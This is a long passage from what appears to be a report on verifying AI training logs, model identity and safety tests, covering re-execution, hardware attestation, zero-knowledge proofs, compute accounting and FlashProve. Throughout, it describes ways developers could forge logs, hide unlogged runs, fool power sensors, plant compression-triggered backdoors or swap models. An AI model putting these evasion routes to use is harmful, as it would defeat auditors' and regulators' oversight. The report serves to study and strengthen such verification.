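The developer doesn't have to keep every checkpoint, but it should not choose which to keep by itself, because it would then know in advance which checkpoints nobody could ever inspect. It could instead log the hashes of 50 checkpoints at a time and let a later public random value select two neighbouring ones to keep, so that an outsider could repeat the training from one to the next. This would keep 40 out of 1,000 checkpoints, and their weights would fill 32 TB, or 160 TB with Adam's averages. The developer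 should also keep the final weights and any checkpoint where the run branched, such as Marin's at steps 80,000 and 160,000.

The developer also has to preserve the training data, which can take a lot of storage. Marin's largest model trained on 18 trillion tokens, which would fill 72 TB at four bytes each. Rights can also limit sharing. Abramov cannot pass on the PDF files behind *AcroMELD* because the rights to them vary, and instead keeps hashes and summary statistics for auditors. But an auditor who never sees the documents cannot tell what the hashes stand for.

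### Why an experiment tracker is not enough

Many developers already use an experiment tracker such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, a program that stores settings and results as the training program reports them. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes a similar tool. It collects parameters, which stay fixed, such as the size of the model; metrics, which change during training, such as the loss; and artifacts, which are files, including checkpoints and code. Padovani and colleagues complain that most tools store all this in proprietary formats, and that developers often lose track of the improvised steps they took to prepare their data. They plan to record every command a developer types.

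More detail would make a tracker's record more useful to the developer, but not much better as evidence. The tracker stores whatever numbers the training program sends, and a short script can send invented ones. The developer also decides which runs to track. Chen and colleagues point out that somebody can edit, delete or regenerate an unprotected log after training without leaving any sign.

Who stores the record makes some difference. If a company runs MLflow on its own server, its administrators control both the entries and the clock. Weights & Biases can send the measurements straight to the cloud, so another firm receives them during the run. That makes backdating harder, provided the other firm keeps its own records and is willing to produce them. A developer could get a similar benefit from any tracker by adding a hash of the tracker's contents to a witnessed log every hour. Neither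 arrangement would show whether the measurements were real.

### When the platform writes the record

*AIBoMGen* deals with this problem by having the platform write the record instead of the developer. The platform trains the developer's model with one of its own approved programs, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the result. It does not accept the developer's own code, because code running inside the platform could falsify the record. The platform can confirm that the training took place because it ran the training itself, unlike the two colleagues in *Hahn v. Wong*, who had read about the experiments but could not confirm that they took place.

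The signed result is an AI bill of materials, an inventory of what went into a model. It extends the lists software companies make of the components in their products. Two standard formats for those lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models, though few developers use them. Other tools compile the inventory afterwards from what the developer wrote on the model's download page, so they would repeat any false statement there.

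*AIBoMGen* reports tests on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Training took from 13 seconds for 5 passes through the data to 231 seconds for 100 passes, and producing the record took about 0.4 seconds each time. These jobs were tiny, and hashing time grows with file size. At one gigabyte per second, an 800 GB checkpoint would take more than 13 minutes to hash, although a large company could divide the work among many machines.

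*AIBoMGen* also claims to detect unauthorised changes to any of the files. It supports this by working through the possible attacks, and gives no count of how many it caught in trials. The reasoning is sound for files altered after the platform has signed the record, because an altered file has a different hash. But the platform does not detect harmful data if the format is correct. A program that escaped its isolated container, or a thief who stole the platform's single signing key, could also produce false records with valid signatures.

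A leading developer would find the restrictions hard to accept because it writes its own training programs and changes them during a run. The platform also cannot yet link one job's record to the next, so it could not represent the branches in Marin's run. The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back a cloud version. For the largest models, the agency would need access to tens of thousands of chips. If the developer ran the platform on its own chips instead, it would control the signing key, and the record would no longer be independent.

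### Why nobody can rebuild a lost record

If a software company loses the log of how it built a program, it can in principle rebuild it and get a new log. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this does not work for a trained model, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

One cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice, and the answer is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Chips that share a calculation may finish in a different order each time, which can change the order of addition, and the tiny differences build up over millions of updates. So if a second run gives different weights, an outsider cannot conclude that the developer's account of the first run was false.

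This is not true of all training software. *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) presents the program that Marin later used for its 32-billion-weight model, and states that the same configuration always produces exactly the same results, even after an interruption. But this only helps someone who knows the configuration. To repeat Marin's run, they would need to change chips at the right steps, go back to the right checkpoints, and switch off one filter for about 6,000 steps, as Marin did by mistake. None of this was in the original plan, and nobody could work it out from the finished weights.

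## Can an outsider check that the logged training really took place?

An outsider can test a training log without repeating the whole run. Suppose the log contains the hashes of a checkpoint at step 10,000, another at step 10,050 and the data used in between. If the developer has kept the checkpoints and data, anyone with suitable chips can load the first checkpoint, train for 50 steps and compare the result with the second. This check, called re-execution, requires the developer to hand over weights and data, so researchers have also worked on methods that keep these secret, using signatures made by the hardware or mathematical proofs about the calculation. None of these methods would reveal a run that the developer never logged. To find one, an inspector would have to account for the time the developer's chips spent working.

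### Repeating parts of the run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a protocol for checking training by re-execution. The trainer saves checkpoints at intervals, starting from the random initial weights, and records which data the program used between them. A verifier picks some pairs of consecutive checkpoints and repeats the training from one to the next. A company could use such a record to show that a stolen model was its own, because the thief would have the final weights but no record of the training that produced them.

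*SciCheck* notes that researchers have constructed false training logs that pass the check and take less computing than honest training. Jia and colleagues had earlier argued that making up a history would take at least as much computing as real training, because running training backwards from the final weights is so hard. A countersigned date would expose a thief's invented history, but not a false log that a developer had planned from the start.

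In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed checking a model's declared training data against its checkpoints. For a short time after training on a piece of text, a language model predicts that text unusually well, so a verifier with the checkpoints can test whether the model saw the declared data in roughly the declared order. But Liu and Sharma found that this method was bad at detecting extra data. If a company accused of copying had trained its model on a competitor's answers as well as everything in the log, the model would still show the expected pattern for the logged data.

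*SciCheck*, from November 2026, returns to re-execution and adds public commitments. Before each attempt, the trainer posts a blueprint to a ledger, fixing the data, the model's design, the settings and the procedure. The ledger keeps every blueprint and its verdict, so rejected attempts stay visible. The trainer then divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, it saves the starting state, the list of data batches and the final weights, and at the end of every epoch it commits to all of these with a single Merkle root. A random value that becomes available only after this commitment determines which segments are checked, and the trainer can delete the saved data for the rest.

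The verifier repeats each selected segment and measures how far its final weights are from the logged ones. It divides this distance by the distance the weights moved during its repeat. The result is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the trainer did no work and logged the starting weights again. The verifier sets the largest mismatch it will accept by repeating segments of a training run of its own.

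*SciCheck* also has a statistical check, which compares measurements of every update in the submitted run with those from the verifier's run. The trial covered 1,620 runs of three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights each. In the dishonest runs, the trainer reversed part of each update, corrupted some of the training data, or skipped the last part of training and made up the record. With ten segments checked per run, *SciCheck* rejected every run with reversed updates or corrupted data. It rejected no honest runs on two of the networks and 4.4% of honest runs on the third.

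Made-up records passed more often. When the trainer had invented 10% of the run, between 31% and 47% of the runs passed, depending on the network. At 30% invented, only 2% to 4% passed, and at 50%, none did. Re-execution accounted for nearly all of the detection. The made-up measurements were copies of real ones with a little noise added, and no statistical detector in the trial distinguished these runs from honest ones much better than chance. Plausible training measurements are therefore very weak evidence that the training happened.

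Repeating ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure used 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources needed to train the model again, because the verifier has to train a reference model. That makes it impractical for a leading model. A verifier could drop the statistical check and lose little, but would still have to do some honest training of its own to decide how much mismatch to allow.

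The design also doesn't require each segment to start where the last one ended, or the final segment to end at the submitted model, so a trainer could log one run and submit a model from another. This should be easy to fix, and *SciCheck* suggests checking both conditions by comparing hashes. *SciCheck* did not test forgers who design their logs to pass re-execution, the kind of attack that had defeated proof-of-learning.

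### How many checks are enough

If a share *s* of the segments is false, one random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − *s*, and *k* checks catch at least one false segment with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. If 5% of the segments are false, 60 checks catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If one segment in 1,000 is false, the probability falls to about 6%.

| Share of segments that are false | 10 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
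|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.8% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% | 95% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run, so checking a longer run means repeating a smaller share of it. A run of a million steps has 20,000 segments of 50 steps, and 60 checks would repeat 0.3% of it. But 3,000 checks would repeat 15%, which could cost millions of dollars for a leading model.

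The chance of catching a false log depends on how much of it is false. A developer that claims a long run it never carried out has to invent most of the segments, so a handful of checks will expose it. A developer that trained briefly on the answers to a safety test may need to hide only a few segments. *SciCheck* calculates that its ten checks would catch a single altered segment between 1.5% and 12% of the time, even in its very short runs. Storage also limits how many checks are possible. A developer that keeps only 20 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints allows only 20 checks, which would catch a log that is 5% false about 64% of the time.

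The developer must not learn too early which parts of the training run the verifier will check. If the verifier has a fixed number of checks and announces its choices after every epoch, the developer can count them and start cheating once they run out.

Liu and Sharma try to protect the steps that nobody repeats. A trainer who swaps the weights between updates breaks their chain of fingerprints. Their software also repeats about 1% of updates at random, so a trainer who cheats within an update may be caught. In their tests, the method detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. However, they spread the false data evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch than if it were concentrated in a few neighboring steps.

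The software also runs on the trainer's own computers. For speed, Liu and Sharma rely on a deliberately scrambled program to sign the entries, and they assume that the trainer can't alter it, imitate it or extract its code. That assumption may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of academic models, one of the uses they propose. But a large company with a lot of money at stake would have the skill and motive to reverse-engineer the program.

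### Getting the same result twice

Re-execution works only if an honest repeat gives nearly the same weights, and rounding differences can prevent this. Even for the small image network in *SciCheck*, some verifiers had to allow a mismatch as high as 0.84, or 84% of the distance that the weights moved. In one case, the trainer stopped 35 steps into a 50-step segment and made up the rest. The segment still passed because its mismatch of 0.58 was below that verifier's limit of 0.65.

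A 2024 method by Srivastava and colleagues controls for these differences between chips, so that an auditor can reproduce the training exactly. The method still needs an auditor who can repeat the training, as Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkLLMPoT*.

For larger models, the best measurements of the slowdown come from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. Forcing identical results added between 1.6% and 8.2% to the training time of a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips. It slows training more when the developer splits individual layers of the model between chips. The existing settings that force identical results in that case cut the speed at which the chips exchange data by 64% to 89%, and the proposal offers only a design for a replacement.

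Chips also make occasional mistakes without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this happens 100 to 1,000 times during a training run for a model with 405 billion weights. An accurate log will therefore contain a few steps that nobody can reproduce, and a dishonest developer could blame a false step on a faulty chip. The researchers list distinguishing chip errors from false entries as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the parties would have to agree in advance how many failed checks to tolerate.

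*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the operator give its complete training record to a data centre that both sides trust, which would repeat the training. The centre could then check almost any property of the run, including the model's design and its data. But the developer would have to send its most valuable secrets off-site.

### Signatures from the hardware

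Attestation lets a verifier learn which program ran on which files without seeing the files. Some processors contain a signing key that their owner can't read and that the manufacturer vouches for. When a program starts in a protected part of the machine, the hardware hashes the program. When the program finishes, the hardware signs a statement containing this hash, the hashes of the inputs and outputs, and sometimes a fresh number supplied by the verifier, which stops the developer from reusing an old statement. The verifier then checks the signature with the manufacturer's help.

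AICert, an early example, came from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, and the company Mithril Security. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) describe how it uses a security chip found on most server motherboards. The chip measures the machine's software as it starts up, then ties the training procedure and data to the resulting weights. They call this proof "irrefutable", but also report that no third party had audited AICert and that its robustness was untested. AICert worked only for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), only with public data, and only on Microsoft's cloud.

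Newer processors can protect a whole virtual computer together with its graphics chip. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, and the developer could change them on disk during the run, so the program hashes each record as it reads it. These hashes would also have revealed Marin's mistake with the mathematics questions.

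Training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, took 425 minutes with these measurements and 401 without, an increase of 5.9%. Fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion weights took at most 2.3% longer. Preparing the data took 60% longer and compiling statistics on it took 74% longer, because the computer does so little else with each record. The machine's protected mode was already on in the runs used for comparison, so these figures leave out any slowdown from that mode.

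The verifier has to trust Intel and NVIDIA. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as intercepting the signals between a processor and its memory, and leave it to other researchers to stop attacks that work out a secret key from a chip's timing or power use. Assuming these attacks won't happen is sensible for a hospital that rents computers from a cloud company. It is much less safe if the machines belong to the AI developer whose claims are in doubt, because that developer has physical access to them. A developer that extracted a key could sign statements about training that never happened.

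Scale is the other difficulty. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged attestation unsuitable for large training runs because the protected mode did not yet work across several graphics chips. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described NVIDIA systems that encrypt the links between their graphics chips and attest to the system as a whole. But a leading run uses a great many such systems at once, so a verifier would need signed statements covering all of them and the network between them.

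Developers with older graphics chips could use a hybrid method. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a protected processor holds the model and generates the random numbers, but sends the heavy calculations to ordinary graphics chips. The processor then repeats a random sample of those calculations to check the results. Because it checks only a sample, it is much more likely to catch widespread cheating than a single false result.

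Attestation shows which program ran, but somebody still has to read that program to know what it did. If the developer keeps the code secret, the verifier gets a valid signature on the hash of an unknown program, which could have done anything with the data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs or asking anyone to trust a chip maker. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain the general method in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The developer rewrites the calculation as a huge set of equations and commits to the weights, the data and the intermediate results. It then produces a short proof that these hidden values satisfy the equations. Anyone can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds.

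The check is fast because some calculations are much easier to verify than to do. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*. The verifier picks a random list of numbers, *r*, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the answer with *C* times *r*. If *C* is wrong, the two almost certainly differ. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this takes over 5,000 times fewer multiplications than recomputing *A* times *B*. Many proof systems for AI use a related technique called sumcheck.

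These shortcuts need exact arithmetic. AI chips round their results, so *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* can differ even when the developer is honest. Existing systems avoid this problem by converting the model to whole numbers, but the proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think this is acceptable when a model answers a question, but not for proving what happened in a particular training run.

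The other obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than using a finished model because it runs for so long, involves random choices, and builds each step on the one before. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. Since then, researchers have proved single updates of much larger models, but mostly for a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

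| System | What the proof covers | Model | Reported time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One training update | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One update of a small add-on | Language models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the update |
| VFT | One update of a small add-on | Size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds on two to four chips |
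| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A finished model's score on chosen text, but none of its training | Language models with 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds for the operations covered |

The figures come from Liang and colleagues and from Xia and colleagues, who warn that the systems differ too much in hardware and settings for a direct comparison. They still show that this kind of proof is far from practical for large training runs. Marin's model with 32 billion weights took 192,000 steps. At four minutes a step, one chip would need almost a year and a half to prove them all, and a step that updates every weight takes far more work than the add-on updates in the table. Proofs also need a lot of memory. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one add-on update for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 TB in total, and fits on a single chip only because the program handles one layer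 at a time.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that fail if the trainer uses an example from outside the approved data, skips an update or changes a setting. A company could use such proofs and keep its data and weights hidden, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) warns that they usually make the training procedure public, because the checking program has to contain it.

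Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe they can avoid most of these problems by proving only random samples of the training. Before the run, the developer commits to its data, its initial weights and a private description of the procedure. During the run, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. An auditor's device on the network cables separately hashes the data that passes between computers, which would make it much harder to fake a run. The developer also keeps the weights from the most recent steps. For a model with 405 billion weights, the weights from 100 steps take up 81 TB.

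The auditor then picks a step at random. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and proves, without revealing the values, that they match the earlier hashes and that a random sample of the individual results is correct. If 1% of the step's results were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would miss the error with a probability of about 10^−20, by the same calculation as for false segments. The proof handles each rounded operation separately, so it can follow the arithmetic the chips actually did.

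Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Earlier researchers had estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would make training around 500,000 times more expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre's group also thinks a deployable proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months, by the middle of 2029.

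Nobody has built the system, and the estimates depend on several things going well. The overhead range leaves out the compute-heavy case in which the developer splits layers between chips, and it covers only the developer's work during training. By the paper's figures, a proof of one complete step would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours. Sixty such proofs would use roughly 4% as much chip time as the training run, so auditors would have to rely on smaller checks most of the time.

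The paper lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest, according to the paper, is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass (the part of training that works out how to change each weight) in the chips' own arithmetic. Nobody has yet done this for a language model with even a million weights, and a fundamental obstacle would mean redesigning the protocol. The design also doesn't cover training by reward, runs spread over several data centres, or models that use only a fraction of their weights for each word, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the large models the paper names. The 36-month estimate therefore looks optimistic, and it applies to a kind of training run that leading developers may no longer use.

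In zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues prove a model's performance instead of its training, which is easier. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Because the proof covers only the finished checkpoint, the time it takes doesn't depend on how long the model was trained, but it also gives no evidence of how the developer made the model.

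### Finding runs that nobody logged

These methods all start from a run that the developer has declared, whereas compute accounting starts from the chips. The inspector estimates how much computing a data centre did in total and checks how much of it the declared runs explain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that if the declared work accounts for nearly all of it, too little is left for a large secret run on the chips that the inspector knows about.

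Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, a total of 21.6 million chip-hours, and its log accounts for 20 million. The gap is only about 7%, but that is 1.6 million chip-hours. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put a run for a model with 405 billion weights at about 10 million, so a run a sixth of that size could go unlogged. Fine-tuning usually needs far less, so it could easily go unlogged too. Comparing logged chip-hours with the total works better for detecting that a large failed attempt was left out. If Marin's log had omitted the discarded attempt at the final stretch, about a seventh of the training would have been missing.

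Two counts of the operations in a training run can disagree even when nobody has falsified them. Training software often recalculates a result because that is faster than fetching it from memory, so the chips do more operations than the model needs. An inspector who compares a count from the chips with an estimate based on the model's size has to know how much the software recalculated.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper on monitoring AI training, proposes another way to connect chips to logs. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes it, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory, or just a hash of it, ideally signed by the chip. An inspector can later ask the developer to show that a logged run produces exactly those weights at that point. A snapshot that matches none of the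 logged runs suggests a hidden run. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify* estimated that this method was one to five years away.

With sensors outside the chips, an inspector would not have to trust the chips' software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current flowing into each chip to check the operator's account of what the chip is doing. If the operator says it is answering users' questions, for example, the inspector checks that it is doing nothing else. The paper reports that a program using only the current can tell training from other work with 97% accuracy on kinds of model that were new to it.

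That accuracy would probably drop against an operator who was trying to hide something. The program learns from examples, so its training covers only the tricks that the inspector thought of. An operator could also use a chip's spare capacity to train a model while the chip is being used to answer questions. The inspector could instead record what the declared work normally looks like and flag anything different, but the operator could run secret training during the recording. Sensors also don't help with chips that the inspector doesn't know exist.

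### Where the data came from

None of the methods described here can verify a log's claims about where the training data came from. Suppose a company logs a file of a million worked answers to mathematics problems as the work of paid contractors, when a competitor's model actually wrote them. The company then trains on the file exactly as the log states. An auditor who repeats the training would get the same checkpoints, the hardware would sign the correct hash, a zero-knowledge proof would succeed, and the chip-hours would match the log. Every check would pass because the only false statement is the file's description, which has no effect on the training.

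*SciCheck* acknowledges a similar limit, since it doesn't verify how the trainer arrived at its blueprint. An auditor who can read the file might recognise the competitor's style, but a zero-knowledge proof hides the text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on hidden samples of the data and proving that it flags no more than an agreed share of them. That might work for some kinds of forbidden content, but it would be much less reliable for deciding whether a contractor or a machine wrote a correct solution to an equation. To support its account, the company would need records from outside the training system, such as the contractors' drafts and invoices. The competitor might still have a log of the questions someone asked its model.

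## How can a released model and its safety tests be tied to particular weights?

The closing entry of a training log contains the hash of the final weights. That hash is enough to tie the log to a released model when people run the exact file the developer hashed, but many people run something else. Companies compress the weights, train them further, and add instructions and filters that the hash does not cover. People who use a model over the internet never receive the file, so they cannot hash it.

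### What a hash of the weights identifies

A hash identifies the exact contents of a file, so an outsider who sees two different hashes knows that the files differ, but not whether the difference matters for how the model behaves. A service can also start behaving very differently while the hash of its weights stays the same, which is a worse problem for safety claims.

| Change | Does the hash of the weights change? | Can the replies change? |
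|---|---|---|
| Saving the same weights in another file format | Yes | No |
| Compressing the weights | Yes | Yes, usually a little |
| Training the model further | Yes | Yes, sometimes a great deal |
| Adding hidden instructions before each conversation | No | Yes |
| Removing a filter that blocks dangerous replies | No | Yes |

For each release, a developer should log hashes of the weights, the hidden instructions, the filters, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the chat template (which marks where each speaker's turn begins). If the developer later trains the model further, the new log entry should include the hash of the old weights, as entries do during the main training run.

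Compression is harder to record. Developers often release weights with 16 bits each, and other people reduce them to about 4 bits so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. This shrinks a model with 400 billion weights from 800 GB to about 200 GB. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the most downloaded models in one popular compressed format on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. None of the 198 collections of files they could assess came with enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and be sure of getting the same file.

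The main gap was the computing environment. The compression program groups the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale for each block, and a tiny rounding difference can change which scale it picks. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the files in four of the collections, but could not reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files from the published information alone. Once they supplied two missing details, a rounding setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, seven of the eight target files matched bit for bit on a common type of processor. They also found a setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested and made the model only 0.06% worse at predicting text, so people who compress models could adopt it with almost no downside.

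Even an exact match shows only that the developer compressed the weights as claimed. Earlier research showed that an attacker can craft weights that behave well at full size but badly once compressed, and repeating the compression would reproduce the same harmful file. A developer that tests only the full-size weights but releases compressed ones has therefore not tested the model its users run.

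### Signed models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for signing model files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) present it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, on behalf of engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can then check its files against the signed list. OpenSSF says the software handles models of any format and size, and lets the signer use Sigstore, a certificate or an ordinary key pair.

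NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models, has also built in the standard. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that companies still have to set up signature checks by hand for the models their servers download. Without these checks, a server will load a model even if someone has tampered with it.

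Large models also take a long time to hash, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every change to a model requires a new hash and a new signature. This is a small burden for a developer that releases a few versions a year, but a larger one for a company that wants to check the weights every time one of its servers starts.

A model signature ties the file to a key, but it is not evidence of how the developer trained the weights or which tests the weights passed. Liu and Tsai add that someone who plants a backdoor while compressing a model can still validly sign the result. Signing also helps only people who have the files, so a customer who only receives replies over the internet needs other evidence of which weights produced them.

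### Proving which model wrote a reply

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that provides this evidence for a large language model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently cannot reliably detect whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the replies on their way out. FlashProve uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are much more practical for a single reply than for a training run.

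The system works in four steps:

1. The provider computes a commitment to its weights and publishes it. This is the model's fingerprint.
2. A user sends a prompt and gets a reply at the normal speed.
3. Afterwards, the provider repeats the calculation on separate hardware, records the operations, and makes a proof that the committed weights give this reply to this prompt under the stated rules.
4. The user's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply.

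The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond that, though the provider must disclose the model's design. The user also needs the exact prompt for the check to work, so the provider would presumably have to reveal any hidden instructions it had added before the user's question.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it sends each token through only a few of its parts, called experts, and so uses about 17 billion weights at a time. The prover does work only for the experts that ran, but it also has to prove that the model chose the right ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements:

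| Task | Result for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Making the fingerprint | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
| Size of each proof | About 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads, or 21 seconds with one |
| Chip time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

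This is a big improvement on the only earlier proof for Maverick, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, though on different and much smaller hardware (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

FlashProve reached 110 tokens a second by working on 24 requests together, which took 223 seconds, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (Sun, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's technical report. A single request took 58 seconds, or 17.6 tokens a second. Both rates count every token in the request, most of which the user could have written. In the main test, each proof covered only the first token of the reply.

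One matching token is weak evidence that the provider didn't substitute another model, because the proof shows what the committed weights would produce, not which model the provider ran. A cheap model and an expensive one will often begin a reply with the same word, but over hundreds of words they are very likely to diverge. Anthropic found that checking every token of the reply took no measurable extra time, at about 39 reply tokens a second.

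Proving every reply would still cost a provider too much. Sun also notes that the 72-fold figure compares FlashProve with only the stage in which an ordinary system reads the request, so the ratio could differ for a long reply. But a provider needs to prove only a sample of its replies. If users picked one in a thousand at random after receiving them, proofs at 70 to 95 times the normal chip time would add 7% to 9.5% to the provider's bill. A provider that had used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one of 60 such checks, by the same calculation as for spot checks on training.

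The prototype could not yet do this for a commercial service. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) lists the main restrictions. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, about two pages of text. It proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, but the chips in most services use rounded decimals, so an honest provider's reply might not match that version's. It also requires the model to pick the highest-scoring token every time, while chatbots usually choose at random among the likely ones. The proof comes after the reply, so a user might act on a tampered answer before finding out.

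There is also some doubt about the software, because Anthropic's model Claude helped write it and Claude's choices can be hard for people to audit. The team therefore wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all describe the same system. A slow checking program written in Lean and the fast one intended for daily use gave the same result on every test proof. This is reassuring, but the tests don't cover proofs that an attacker designs to fool the fast program.

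### The tested version and the released version

When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, but Meta had entered what its announcement called an experimental chat version, tuned for conversation. People who downloaded Maverick got different weights. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules. When it tested the released version, that version came 32nd.

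If LMArena had published a hash of the weights it ranked, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen that the files were different from the ranked ones. When a leaderboard reaches a model over the internet, the developer would also have to prove which weights were answering, for instance with a system like FlashProve. Neither the hash nor the proof would have revealed how many versions Meta had tried. Singh and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), counted 27 private versions Meta had tested on LMArena before the launch. The public would have needed a log of every attempt to learn about those.

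The same gap in a safety test could do more harm than a misleading place on a leaderboard, because a regulator might approve one model while the public uses another. Constantin notes that outside evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that they are testing the model the company serves to customers. The evaluator would ask for the fingerprint before the test and spot-check replies against it. Months later, a customer could check a reply against the same fingerprint.

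### Safety tests inside protected hardware

Often the developer does not want to hand over its weights, and the evaluator does not want to hand over its questions because the developer could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by putting both into an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look inside.

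First, the evaluator and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions. The developer sends its encrypted weights to the enclave, and the evaluator sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall score. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions, and the enclave publishes this statement in a public log. Later, the developer can use another enclave to offer the model to users. That enclave loads only weights whose hash matches that of the tested weights, and users get a signed statement with each reply.

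The hardware's signature is evidence that the test took place. The witnesses in *Hahn v. Wong* could not provide that kind of evidence for Hahn's experiments. Protecting an evaluation also takes far fewer resources than protecting a training run, because an evaluation needs much less computing.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on a small version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and handled 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an unprotected graphics chip. At those speeds, a test of 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of about 8 minutes. By the prices in the paper's results, the enclave costs $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics chip's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for ordinary processors without the enclave.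 Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected graphics chips to cost perhaps five times the normal amount.

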